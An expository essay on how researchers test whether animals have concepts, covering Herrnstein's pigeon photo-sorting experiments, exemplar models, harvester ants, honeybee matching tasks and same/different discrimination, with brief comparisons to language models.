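# Tests for concepts in animals and in language models

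## What it means to say that a creature has a concept

A concept is a component of a thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in other thoughts. Adults can usually show that they have a concept of birds by explaining what a bird is, why a bat is not one, and what would change their minds about a doubtful case. Animals cannot explain any of this. For decades psychologists have trained pigeons, monkeys and other animals to sort pictures and objects, often with impressive results, and philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether the sorting shows concepts or only a trained response to colours, shapes and smells. That argument led to several behavioural tests for concepts. Researchers can now also apply these tests to language models, which are computer systems that, unlike animals, produce fluent text.

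### What concepts do

Philosophers mostly identify concepts by their functions. Prinz (2005) lists several in *Concepts*, the most basic of which is to serve as parts of thoughts. A person with a concept of aardvarks can think that aardvarks are nocturnal, have four legs or eat insects, if the person also has concepts of those properties. Concepts also let people sort things. A concept of turtles lets someone tell that two animals are both turtles. Many philosophers allow concepts of individuals too, so that recognising a particular turtle counts as sorting it into a class with one member. Concepts also support inference, so anyone who classifies an object as a shovel can infer that people dig with it, even when nobody is digging.

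A creature that can both sort things and draw inferences about them can apply what it learns from one case to the next. In Shea's (2024) example in *Concepts*, a person who classifies something as a bird can expect it to fly off, and a person who learns that birds have feathers stores that fact with the concept and can apply it to the next bird.

A creature can do one of these jobs without the others, which is much of the reason there is more than one test. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as two different categories of sound, but as Shea points out, they can do this without any representation of the "r" sound that they could use in deliberate thinking. So a brain can sort things into categories very well without having concepts of those categories. The same may be true of a pigeon sorting photographs.

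There is less agreement about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) distinguishes three main views. The first is that a concept is a mental representation, something in the thinker's head that stands for cats or for tallness. The second is that it is an ability, so that having the concept of a cat is just being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. The third is that it is an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word, which different thinkers can grasp. Cognitive scientists mostly take the first view, and most work on animals is based on it. A working definition consistent with that view is that a concept is a mental representation of a kind, a property or an individual that a creature can use in more than one thought or task. Researchers disagree about what more is required. Nearly all of the same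 questions can also be asked in terms of abilities.

Shea distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles is mistaken, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, but the belief is still about arthritis. An animal could likewise have a concept of trees even if it knew very little of what a botanist knows about them and was wrong about some of it.

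### Recognising an X and recognising something as an X

Much of the later argument rests on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Colin Allen and the zoologist Marc Hauser in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991). They were responding to a well-known experiment in which pigeons learned to peck or not depending on whether a photograph showed, say, a tree. Many readers took the result as proof that pigeons have a concept of trees. Allen and Hauser accepted that some internal representation must guide the pecking, but doubted that it had to be a concept.

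Their counterexample is a person who knows nothing about engines but learns to pick distributors out of a pile of parts. A distributor is the part of an older petrol engine that sends current to each spark plug in turn. Distributors have a family resemblance in shape, and with practice the person identifies nearly all of them correctly. The person still does not have the concept of a distributor, because the sorting only requires representing the parts' shape.

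Once the sorter learns what a distributor does, the pile looks the same as before, but the sorter can now accept an odd-looking part that does the same job and reject a part that has the right shape but the wrong function. In Allen and Hauser's terms, the untaught sorter recognises distributors but does not recognise anything *as* a distributor. Saying that a creature recognises Xs describes only how it sorts things, whereas saying that it recognises something *as* an X claims that its representation of Xs is separate from the perceptual features it uses to spot them.

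The untaught sorter in the example lacks the concept of a distributor because they have no information about distributors beyond their looks. Allen and Hauser reject the idea that the sorter lacks it because a dummy distributor would fool them. A good enough dummy would fool a mechanic too, at least for a while, and nobody had tested the pigeons on realistic models of trees.

The *extension* of a category is the set of things it covers, and its *intension* is the property that something must have to belong to it. Two categories can have the same extension but different intensions. In the pile of engine parts, "has roughly this shape" and "sends current to the spark plugs in turn" cover exactly the same objects, but adding a part that had only one of these properties would separate them. Allen and Hauser call such properties "accidentally coextensive". Similarly, a person can have two concepts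 of a single object. Shea gives the example of the Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for the star they saw in the morning and another for the star they saw in the evening, without realising that both were Venus.

A creature's success at sorting can show that it picks out the right extension under the conditions of the experiment, but not which intension, if any, it represents. "Discrimination" usually means responding differently to members and non-members of a category, by whatever cue. "Classification" is more demanding because the creature must treat something as a member of the category, in a way that could be mistaken and corrected.

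Workers of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* pick up dead nestmates and carry them to a refuse pile. The entomologist E. O. Wilson, quoted by Allen and Hauser, reported that the ants do the same with bits of paper treated with an extract of dead ants, and with almost any object daubed with oleic acid, a chemical that decaying corpses give off. They will even carry off a living nestmate if it smells of the acid. In the ordinary life of the nest, the things that smell of oleic acid are the dead ants. We can therefore fairly conclude that the ants recognise dead ants, but not that they recognise them as dead.

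People also rely on signs of death, which are sometimes misleading. But they use many different signs and revise their judgments of how reliable each one is. For example, people treated the absence of a pulse as conclusive before cardiopulmonary resuscitation, but now treat it only as evidence. Allen and Hauser take this capacity for revision to show that people represent death separately from its signs.

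The ant case also has a practical lesson. Decades of watching undisturbed nests would not have exposed the ants' reliance on smell. It came out when somebody put the cue on an object outside the category. An experiment on concepts is informative roughly to the extent that it does this, by separating the category from the cues that normally go with it. (The distinction has less bite for properties such as red or square, where there may be little to the category beyond how it looks. Allen and Hauser set those aside.)

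### Evidence for a concept and the definition of having one

It is easy to confuse what having a concept consists in with what evidence would justify crediting a creature with one. *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds* (Parellada, 2021) quotes an analogy that Allen used to separate the two. If the police find a victim's blood on a man's socks, they have good grounds for suspecting him of murder. But being a murderer does not consist in having blood on one's socks, since many murderers have none on theirs and people can get blood on their socks innocently.

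Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, proposed looking for evidence that an animal has a concept in signs that it monitors its own sorting errors, and argued that researchers can find such signs without relying on language. It is disputed whether conditions like these are only evidence, and Parellada thinks they amount to a view about what concepts are.

How to interpret an experiment depends on whether passing the test is only evidence that a creature has a concept or is part of having it. If it is only evidence, a failure may mean little, since the animal may have been bored or may not have seen the picture properly, and a pass may have some other cause. If it is part of having the concept, a creature that truly cannot pass does not have the concept, and there is nothing further to find out. Two people can therefore agree about everything an animal did and still disagree about whether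 it has a concept.

### Why the lack of speech is a problem

A dog chases a cat across a yard towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up into the oak. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who took the example from Norman Malcolm, thought we have no right to say, as most people would, that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), he argued that the dog's behaviour doesn't settle whether it takes the cat to be in the oak, in the oldest tree in the yard, or in the tree the cat went up last time, which are all the same tree. Davidson added that a belief about trees makes sense only against a background of other beliefs, such as that trees grow and have roots, and that nobody has grounds for attributing all of those to a dog.

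This is the problem of intension again, applied to whole beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the example of Sam, who may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals but not that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they were the same man. We can easily find out what Sam believes by asking him, but we can't ask the dog.

Speech does not fully remove the difficulty of identifying a creature's concepts, because a speaker's words also fit more than one interpretation. The philosopher David Armstrong pointed out that when people describe what a dog believes, they usually identify what the belief is about and leave open how the dog conceives of it. The dog may think of a cat as something to chase and not as a small mammal. Its concept would then differ from a human's, but that is no reason to deny that it has one.

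Careful experiments can also narrow down the possible descriptions. Some birds hide food in thousands of places and come back for it later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts, experimenters have found that birds of one such species retrieve the more perishable items first, and change their strategy when a favourite food starts to spoil quickly. Birds that have themselves stolen food will move their own stores if another bird watched them hide it. This does not tell anyone precisely how a bird thinks of a worm. It does make it hard to explain the bird's behaviour without supposing that it represents what it hid, where, and with what prospects of finding it still edible. Davidson's argument seems strongest as a warning about how exactly one can state an animal's thoughts, and it is much weaker as a reason to think that there are none. (Davidson did not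 offer this particular argument as a proof that animals cannot think.)

Davidson had another argument that was meant as such a proof. To have any belief, he argued, a creature must understand that beliefs can be false. To understand that, it needs the concept of belief, and only a creature with language can have that concept. If this claim about what thinking consists in is right, no amount of clever sorting by an animal without language could be enough. But many critics have complained that it is far from clear why a creature should need the concept of belief to believe something.

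Even researchers who reject Davidson's conclusions face ambiguous behaviour. Allen and Hauser imagined an experiment on vervet monkeys, a species in which mothers know their own infants' calls. Some days after an infant has died, researchers play a recording of its distress call from a hidden loudspeaker. If the mother searches, perhaps she takes the infant to be missing. If she ignores the call, perhaps she has registered that the infant is gone for good, and Allen and Hauser thought this would be the most telling result. But a vervet can't explain her reaction as a human mother could, and they conceded that a mother who does nothing may also not have heard the call, may have been absorbed in something else, or may have taken it for another infant's.

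Psychologists have long handled this kind of ambiguity with a rule that goes back to the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1894 against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty where a lower one would explain what it did. His example was Tony, a fox terrier who let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Tony may have understood how the latch worked, or may only have come to associate it with getting out to the road. The rule is useful, but it is not obvious that explanations using lower faculties are more often true, or even which explanation is simpler, because a single sophisticated ability may account for a dozen behaviours that would otherwise need a dozen separate habits. It helps more to ask what each explanation predicts about a case the animal has not yet encountered.

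### Four tests

Philosophers and psychologists have mainly used four tests for whether a creature has a concept. In a discrimination test, the creature must respond differently to members and non-members of a category. In a transfer test, it must apply the category to instances it has never met, or apply a relation such as sameness to new items. In an error detection test, it must register that it has misclassified something. In a recombination test, it must be able to rearrange the elements of its thoughts. For example, if it can represent the cat as up the tree and the dog as on the lawn, it must also be able to represent the dog as up the tree.

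### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them, that developers train to predict text. During training, the network receives a stretch of text, most of it by human authors, and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. An automatic procedure compares this prediction with what actually came next and slightly adjusts the connections to make the right continuation more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. Shea traces the basic principle to an older idea in linguistics, that one can identify a word's meaning from the words that tend to occur near it. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage engineers call post-training. Work on improving the models has increasingly concentrated on this stage,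 according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international scientific review of AI.

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that speech was the only certain sign of thought in a body, and concluded that animals do not think because they do not speak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out that argument alongside his claim that animals lack reason because their skill in some tasks does not carry over to others. For these tests, a language model is almost the reverse of an animal, because it can produce large amounts of text on nearly any subject but does little else. It does not forage, hide food or search for missing young, and when it operates a computer program, it generally does so by writing commands.

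Allen and Hauser's engine sorter knew what a distributor looked like but not what it was for. A model trained only on text can describe the distributor's purpose in detail and name the parts on either side of it, without having received an image of one. But it learned to do so from the writings of people who already had the concept, so its answer is not the same kind of evidence of having the concept as an identical answer from a person who had worked on engines.

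## Telling members of a category from non-members

Allen and Hauser were answering a pigeon experiment from Richard Herrnstein's laboratory at Harvard. In 1964 Herrnstein and Donald Loveland had trained pigeons to peck a key when a colour slide showed a person and not to peck when it didn't. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) then tried trees, water and one particular woman in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*. They used photographs because the usual laboratory stimuli, such as a pure tone or a red disc of fixed size, are so unlike what animals have to sort outside the laboratory. Acorns differ in size, shape and colour, and a mouse has to be wary of cats that don't look much like each other.

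### Trees, water and one woman

Cable took the pictures in all four New England seasons. There were 1,840 for the tree experiment, 1,760 for water and 1,600 for the woman, and about half of each set contained the target. The trees were near or far, whole or partly hidden, and often so far to one side that a person glancing at the slide could miss them. The water pictures ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to a small puddle. The woman, who was in her late twenties, let Cable photograph her from time to time for about a year.

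The slides without the target included some near misses. A vine climbing a cement wall and a stalk of celery, leaves and all, counted as non-trees. Many of the slides without water showed something blue, smooth or shiny, and some showed ice or snow. One of the slides without the woman showed her husband wearing her scarf, and another showed a different woman in her apartment. (The experimenters left shrubs and bushes out altogether, which saved them from having to decide which ones were trees.)

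Eleven hungry pigeons were tested, four with trees, three with water and four with the woman. Each day a bird saw 80 slides in a shuffled order, for about half a minute each. When the slide showed the target, pecking the key brought food at irregular intervals, on average every 30 seconds. When it did not, pecking brought nothing, and the slide stayed up until the bird had gone ten seconds without a peck. The experimenters then compared how fast the bird pecked at each slide. They ignored pecks after the first food on a slide, because the food itself showed that the target was present.

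After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions with only new slides, 800 in each experiment. Each bird's score was the probability that it pecked faster at a slide with the target than at one without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The average was 0.85 for trees, 0.79 for water and 0.79 for the woman. Three of the four birds tested on trees scored around 0.9 and the fourth about 0.75. The birds did clearly better than chance in 103 of the 108 recorded sessions, and they did no worse than in training sessions that mixed old slides with new ones.

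Herrnstein and colleagues worried that the birds might be using something other than the pictures, such as a flicker of light or a click from the equipment. So they chose one set of new slides that they themselves found easy and another that they found hard. On the hard set, nine of the eleven birds dropped to roughly chance. On the easy set, four birds did unusually well, five did about as well as before, and two that had just been through the hard set failed again. This is good evidence that the birds were using the pictures, with one possible exception, a bird that neither set affected much. It is weaker evidence that they were sorting as people do, because only four birds did both better than usual on the easy slides and worse than usual on the hard ones.

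The experimenters could not find any feature that all the tree slides shared. A tree did not have to be green, leafy, woody or upright for the birds to peck at it, and many green, leafy things were not trees. The experimenters suggested that pigeons respond to clusters of features, much as people do, and have an inborn tendency to infer certain categories from a few examples. They did not mean that pigeons are born with a category for each thing they can sort, since one of those things was a particular woman living in Cambridge around 1970, whom the birds had never met. The birds could see trees some 200 yards from their loft, but the only water they could see was in their drinking cups and perhaps an occasional mop pail.

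Allen and Hauser correctly complained that the paper never defines "concept". They also complained that, apart from its title, the paper uses the word only in connection with humans. This is not quite right, since the results section states that all three experiments "demonstrated a concept involving a class of natural objects".

### The capuchins

In 1988 the psychologists D'Amato and van Sant tested whether capuchin monkeys could tell slides with people from slides without. According to Allen and Hauser, D'Amato and van Sant thought they had evidence that the monkeys represented the concept of a person. But they admitted that they could not tell from their experiments whether the monkeys' behaviour was guided by a concept or was stimulus generalisation, which is responding to a new thing because it resembles things that brought a reward before. They also doubted that more work of this kind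 would be fruitful, partly because nobody was sure what a concept was.

Their pessimism is understandable, because a new picture of a person nearly always looks like one the monkey has already seen. A monkey with a concept of people and a monkey that relies on resemblance to earlier pictures will respond to it in much the same way, so we cannot tell them apart by showing them another thousand slides.

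### Sorting by similarity

In a simple model of sorting by resemblance, a pigeon keeps some record of every slide it has seen and of whether pecking at it was rewarded. Let *d* be the distance between two slides, meaning how different they look to the bird, and let their similarity be exp(−*d*). Slides that look identical have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. Similarity falls to about 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3, so a close match counts for far more than a distant one. For a new slide, the bird adds up the slide's similarity to all the remembered trees and, separately, to all the remembered non-trees. The probability that it treats the new slide as a tree is the first total divided by the sum of the two.

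A bird might remember only two trees and two non-trees, then see a new picture that lies at distance 1 from one tree, 2 from the other, and 3 from each non-tree.

- Similarity to the trees: exp(−1) + exp(−2) = 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503
- Similarity to the non-trees: exp(−3) + exp(−3) = 0.050 + 0.050 = 0.100
- Probability of "tree": 0.503 / (0.503 + 0.100) ≈ 0.83

So the bird treats the picture as a tree about five times in six. It can do this without a concept of a tree if it remembers four slides and which of them were rewarded, and has some sense of how alike two pictures look.

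The model can cope with near misses as well. Suppose the celery slide lies at distance 2 from each of the two trees, but at distance 1 from a remembered non-tree that happened to show cabbages, and at distance 3 from the other non-tree. The totals are then 0.27 for trees and 0.42 for non-trees, which makes the probability of "tree" about 0.39, and the bird will usually hold back. (These distances are invented. The point is only that a leafy green non-tree is no special problem for a bird that remembers other leafy green non-trees.)

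Psychologists call this an exemplar model, after the remembered instances, or exemplars, that it uses. Its weakness is that it takes the distances between stimuli as given. Herrnstein and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They accepted that one could describe their results as stimulus generalisation, but pointed out that the stimuli in the usual generalisation experiment vary along a known physical scale, such as wavelength or loudness. Nobody could name the scale on which a bare oak is close to a distant pine and far from a stalk of celery. They added that calling the result generalisation explained little, because there was no satisfactory theory of generalisation either.

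If trees are already close together in the model's distances, the bird's visual system has done most of the sorting before any adding up, and the model does not explain how. But a visual system can sort trees this way without giving the bird anything it could use in a second task.

Herrnstein and de Villiers suggested in 1980 that rewarding a pigeon for pecking at trees may only reveal a grouping that the bird's perception had already made. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008), in *Concept Learning in Animals*, take this to mean that stimulus generalisation is the root of conceptual behaviour rather than a rival to it, and that this is true of people as well as pigeons. They think a child begins learning to call cats "cat" in much the same way.

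### Memory and arbitrary groupings

The exemplar model requires a large memory for pictures, which pigeons have. *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons* (Cook, Levison and colleagues, 2005) cites a study by Vaughan and Greene as the most extensive before it. Vaughan and Greene's pigeons learned which 160 of 320 pictures led to a reward, even though the experimenters had chosen the 160 at random. Cook and colleagues trained two pigeons for about 700 sessions, adding 20 or 30 pictures at a time and randomly assigning each one to a left or a right response. They estimated that the birds had memorised about 830 pairings of picture and response. Live Science's *Bird Brains Actually Brilliant* describes later work by Joël Fagot and Cook, in which pigeons reached their limit at 800 to 1,200 pictures, while baboons learned at least 3,500 to 5,000 without reaching a limit.

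For most of their training, Herrnstein's birds saw slides from a pool of 500 to 700. They could have memorized that many slides individually, so only success with new slides would be evidence that they had grasped a category.

Random groupings are also a useful control. If pigeons learned every category by rote, they should learn a random collection of slides as easily as they learn trees. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports that pigeons can learn random collections, but far more slowly. In one experiment with geometric objects seen from different angles, they could not learn the random grouping at all. So pigeons do perceive some similarity among the members of a real category. The exemplar model also predicts that random groupings are harder, because a slide's closest neighbours are as likely as not to belong to the wrong group.

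Experiments by Bhatt, Wasserman and their collaborators give more direct evidence that pigeons use remembered examples. Their pigeons had four keys, one each for cats, flowers, cars and chairs, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Birds trained on ten pictures of each kind scored 81 per cent on those pictures and 64 per cent on new ones. In another experiment, birds trained on one, four or twelve examples of each category. Those with one example learned in 6 days, those with four in 11 and those with twelve in 22, but their scores on new pictures were 27, 45 and 62 per cent respectively. Zentall and colleagues suggest, in line with the exemplar model, that a bird with more examples in memory is more likely to have one that resembles the new picture.

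The pigeons could still learn the categories without seeing any picture twice. Four birds shown 2,000 snapshots with no repeats reached 70 per cent correct by the last ten of 50 sessions. Other birds alternated between a fixed set of slides and fresh ones, and ended at 85 per cent on the fixed set and 66 per cent on the fresh ones. They seem to have learned both the individual slides and something more general about the categories. This is compatible with their having concepts, since people also remember particular chairs, but the birds could have done it without concepts.

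Animals sometimes sort training images correctly only because they have memorised them. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to tell benign from malignant masses in mammograms, a task that is hard even for people. After almost twelve weeks, two birds had reached about 80 per cent on the training images and two about 60, while a fifth never beat chance. All of them failed on new images, including the best two, whose training scores alone would have suggested that they had learned to tell the masses apart.

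### Which features the animals use

Researchers can also find out what an animal has learned by looking for the features that control its choices. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2012) concluded that pigeons probably reduce a category of complex pictures to a few visual features or dimensions. Pusch and colleagues describe the common elements model, which shows how pigeons could do this without remembering individual pictures. The model treats each picture as a set of visual elements, some shared by many members of a category and others found in only one picture. After each trial, the links between the elements present and the response change in proportion to the error in predicting reward. Elements that reliably predict food come to control pecking, and most of these are shared by category members. The model reproduces much of what pigeons do in these tasks, and in several experiments it matched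 pigeons more closely than it matched people.

Under both models, pigeons should struggle when appearance is a poor guide to category. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues gave pigeons one such task, sorting 80 pictures of a closed curve and a dot by whether the dot was inside the curve. Moving the dot a short way across the line changes the right answer but hardly changes the picture. The pigeons failed for 49 sessions. They succeeded only after the experimenters coloured the insides bright red and then darkened the red in steps to black, and even then had limited success with new curves.

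Monkeys sort pictures better than a crude version of the similarity account would predict. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Okazawa and colleagues (2026) had three rhesus monkeys drag pictures into one of two boxes according to a hidden rule, such as animate or inanimate. The monkeys learned most rules within a few days. After training on 100 pictures, they sorted thousands of new ones, and they did about as well with kinds of object absent from training as with kinds included in it. They could also sort cartoons, silhouettes and pictures without colour, so they cannot have relied on any single obvious cue.

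The researchers then compared the monkeys with computer models of vision. Models that used simple measures such as colour and texture sorted only about 60 per cent of the pictures correctly. Neural networks trained on photographs sorted over 90 per cent correctly and also predicted the monkeys' choices better. The monkeys had trouble when the category depended on knowledge rather than appearance. They got between 46 and 64 per cent right when sorting objects related to fire from those related to water, and they performed at chance when sorting objects of Western culture from those of Eastern culture. People found both tasks easy. The researchers do not claim that the monkeys have a concept such as "mammal". Their results fit the idea that sophisticated vision is enough for a great deal of sorting, without any further understanding of what the objects are.

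### Why sorting is not enough

Harvester ants, which carry live nestmates out of the nest if they are daubed with oleic acid, are the standard example of sorting without a concept. A worker that comes across a corpse first touches it repeatedly with her antennae, but the smell determines whether she removes it. E. O. Wilson called the ants "very narrow-minded on the subject". Monsó (2019) points out in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* that the worker does not infer from the daubed ant's movement that she is alive. Rats similarly bury things that smell of putrescine or cadaverine, two chemicals that decaying rats give off, even an anaesthetised rat or a piece of wood.

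Monsó finds the same conclusion in three of the most influential papers on animal concepts, by Colin Allen, by Hans-Johann Glock, and by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels. All three hold that discrimination is not enough, partly because an animal can pick out the right things by a cue that happens to go with them. Another reason is that the ant's response is rigid, whereas a creature that classifies can reach the same judgment from different cues, act on it in different ways, or ignore the cue. Glock adds that we can't properly describe the ant as making a mistake, because she was not trying to follow a rule and could not have done otherwise.

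Whether pigeons have concepts is much harder to decide than whether ants do. The pigeons learned their categories within weeks, no single cue explains what they did, and one category was pictures of a woman they had never met. Allen and Hauser proposed that a creature with a concept should be able to take information from a variety of perceptual inputs and use it in a range of situations. The experiment tested the pigeons thoroughly on varied inputs, but pecking was the only response it allowed, so it did not test whether they could use the information in other ways.

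In 1950 the behaviourists Keller and Schoenfeld defined a concept as generalisation within a class together with discrimination between classes. A review reposted online as *conceptualization in pigeons evolution* (2016) takes up this definition. Pigeons meet it easily, but ants seem to meet it too, since they treat one corpse like another and treat corpses differently from healthy nestmates. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore needs another word for what people know about death and ants don't.

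### Sorting by language models

In 1976 Herrnstein and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats. Machines now do this routinely, and a language model can sort a list of nouns into trees and non-trees without special training. This is no more conclusive as evidence of a concept than the pigeons' pecking. Words for trees occur in similar sentences, near words such as "bark" and "prune", so a similarity model that compared the contexts of words instead of the looks of objects would get most of the list right. It would have little trouble with celery, because people mostly write about it as a vegetable. Text can also supply categories that looks do not. In Zhang and colleagues' study, networks that had learned from pictures paired with text scored above chance both on the fire-and-water task and at telling Western from Eastern objects. Whatever features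 researchers may find inside a language model, its success at sorting words doesn't show whether it has a concept of a tree or has only picked up how people write about trees.

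## Applying a category to new instances and new relations

Herrnstein's pigeons sorted slides they had never seen, so in one sense they had applied a category to new instances. But a new slide of a tree usually looked something like an old one, so the pigeons could have relied on that resemblance. How much a transfer test can show depends on how the new items differ from the training items.

### Kinds of novelty

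Animals cope easily with small differences between instances. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) gives the example of a chimpanzee who has learned to pull an apple within reach with a stick. She can still do this when the stick is thicker or the apple is green instead of red. Povinelli doubts many claims about ape intelligence, but calls the chimpanzee's representations abstract because they leave out such details. However, the green apple still looks like an apple, so stimulus generalisation can explain her behaviour.

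An animal's success with new items is harder to explain by resemblance when they look unlike the old ones. Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues taught chimpanzees to use one label for a bean-cake, an orange and some bread, and another for a stick, a key and some money. According to Zentall and colleagues, two of the three chimpanzees then correctly labelled new foods and new tools. The main thing foods share is that chimpanzees eat them, although Zentall and colleagues accept that the objects' appearance may have helped.

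Pigeons can also apply what they learn about some members of a group to the rest, even when the group has no common look. In 1988 Vaughan divided photographs of trees into two sets at random. Pecking at only one set brought food, and Vaughan repeatedly switched which set it was. Eventually the birds needed only a few slides at the start of a session to find out which set currently brought food, and responded correctly to the rest. This was not transfer to new instances, because the pigeons had seen all the slides before, but it resembles what Shea describes in people, who learn something about one bird and apply it to the next.

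Moving a test from sight to another sense, such as smell, removes visual resemblance, since a smell has no colour or shape. Testing a relation between items can also remove it, if the experimenter chooses the items well. "Same" describes a pair of things, and two pairs can both be "same" pairs with nothing else in common. For example, two red discs look much more like a red disc beside a green one than like two trombones. An animal that sorted pairs by how their members look would therefore tend to put the two red discs in the wrong group.

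Relations on a scale, such as "larger", are less useful for this purpose. Suppose an animal gets food for choosing a disc 6 cm across and nothing for choosing one of 5 cm. Offered 6 cm and 7 cm, it picks 7 cm, as if it had learned to choose the larger. In 1937 the psychologist Kenneth Spence showed how this could happen without any grasp of "larger". Reward makes 6 cm and nearby sizes more attractive, while the lack of reward makes 5 cm and nearby sizes less attractive. Together, the two effects move the most attractive size to somewhere above 6 cm, so the animal may choose the 7 cm disc for its own size, not because it is the larger of the two. Zentall and colleagues note that later data challenge Spence's account, but it is hard to rule out in any single experiment. The account does not apply to sameness, which does not lie on a scale as size does.

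An animal could memorize every training pair, so the experimenter has to test it with items that did not appear in training.

### Honeybees in a Y-shaped maze

The best-known transfer result comes from honeybees, which have fewer than a million neurons. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained free-flying bees to enter a Y-shaped maze for sugar water. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the procedure. Each bee passed a sample at the entrance and then chose between two arms, one marked with the same stimulus as the sample and the other with a different one. The sugar water was in the matching arm, which was sometimes the left and sometimes the right. One group trained on blue and yellow discs, and another on black-and-white gratings with vertical or horizontal stripes.

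After 60 trials, the experimenters tested the colour group with gratings and the grating group with colours. Both groups chose the stimulus that matched the sample, although they had no experience with the new stimuli. Bees that had learned to match smells also matched colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample, and transferred that too. The experimenters gave no reward during the transfer tests, so the bees cannot have learned the answers during them.

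The bees averaged only around 75 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50, according to Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*. The bees also needed 60 trials, whereas a bee can learn that a particular colour or smell brings food in about three. But chance is not a plausible explanation, because bees choosing at random would have had a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of doing as well with the gratings, according to Lee (2001) in *same difference*, a news report on the experiment. A review, *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, adds that nobody had shown transfer of matching from one sense to another even in nonhuman primates.

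Giurfa argues that the result is not explained by flower constancy, a foraging bee's habit of staying with one species of flower while it yields nectar. Under that explanation, a bee that saw blue at the entrance could have just stayed with blue. Giurfa's reasons are that constancy depends on a reward from the flower, which the sample didn't give, and that it would make bees worse at the opposite rule, which they learned.

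Cope and colleagues offer a better simple explanation, a computer model based on a part of the bee's brain called the mushroom bodies. Cells there respond strongly when the bee first meets a stimulus, and up to 50 per cent less when it meets the stimulus again within a few minutes. In the model, a few inhibitory neurons collect this activity, and their threshold is high enough that they fire only when the stimulus is not a repeat. They can hold back the neurons that make the bee approach. When the model bee flies to the non-matching arm and finds no sugar, this inhibition strengthens, and the bee then tends to avoid anything it has not just met. If the sugar is in the non-matching arm, the inhibition weakens and the bee comes to prefer that arm. The process works the same way whether the stimulus is blue or striped, so it carries over to new stimuli. The model learned at about the same rate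 as real bees and showed similar transfer.

If real bees work this way, sameness is something like a perceptible feature for them, because a repeated stimulus produces a weaker response than a new one. A bee could then pass the test by approaching whatever feels familiar. Giurfa thinks models of this kind show how a small brain can have a concept of sameness, and argues that bees meet the criteria researchers apply to vertebrates. It is fair to hold both to the same criteria, but that leaves open whether the criteria are good enough. Some evidence suggests that bees do more than track familiar colours when matching. In another experiment, they matched displays by the number of items, two or three, when the colours, shapes and arrangement had all changed, though they sometimes failed at four.

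A same/different task requires more than matching, because the animal must give one response to any pair of identical items and another to any pair of different ones. The animal isn't choosing between the items, so it can't succeed by picking the more familiar one. Ferry, Hespos and Gentner (2015) note in *Prelinguistic relational concepts* that many species, including pigeons, macaques and honeybees, can match objects, but that species vary sharply in their performance on same/different tasks.

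### The number of training items

Pigeons trained on only a few items often seem to learn nothing general about sameness, but with larger training sets they transfer to new items. According to *Comparative Cognition*, an encyclopedia entry, pigeons trained on pairs of pictures transfer fully to new ones once the training set reaches between 128 and 512 pictures. Zentall and colleagues report the same trend in Old World and New World monkeys. Chimpanzees are the exception, since infant chimpanzees that had learned to match with only two objects, a lock and a cup, matched a variety of new objects on the first test trial.

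The arithmetic suggests why more items help. Eight pictures make 8 identical pairs and 28 different ones, and a pigeon could learn all 36 by heart. With 128 pictures there are 8,256 pairs, and with 512 there are 131,328. Pigeons seem to reach their limit at around a thousand memorised pictures, so with a large set they have to find some other solution. (A large set also makes it likelier that a new picture resembles a trained one, so the improvement isn't pure gain in abstraction.)

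Failures after training on a small set are therefore weak evidence that an animal cannot represent sameness. Pigeons that fail after training on eight pictures may have found memorising easier, or been put off by the new pictures, since other pigeons succeed after training on 512. Zentall and colleagues mention that pigeons tend to be wary of anything new, which by itself could make them fail a transfer test.

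An earlier experiment by Zentall and others used four hues and introduced no new ones in the test. In training, each sample hue appeared with only two of the other three as the non-matching choice. In the test, the third hue replaced either the matching or the non-matching choice. Birds trained to match did badly when it replaced the matching choice and as well as ever when it replaced the other. Birds trained to choose the odd one out showed the same pattern, even though the correct choice was still present when the matching hue was missing. Both groups had evidently learned to look for the match, one to peck it and the other to avoid it.

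### Sixteen icons and two icons

Pigeons learn a same/different task faster when the displays contain many items. In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman describe training four pigeons with computer icons scattered over a grid. Each display had either 16 copies of one icon or 16 different icons. The birds pecked one button for "same" and another for "different". After 4,800 trials they were right 93 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of the time with 16 icons they had never seen.

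The birds' success on the larger displays is not enough to show that they had the concept of sameness. When the experimenters moved them to smaller displays, the birds kept answering "same" to displays of two different icons, and these displays made them stop pecking within a day or two.

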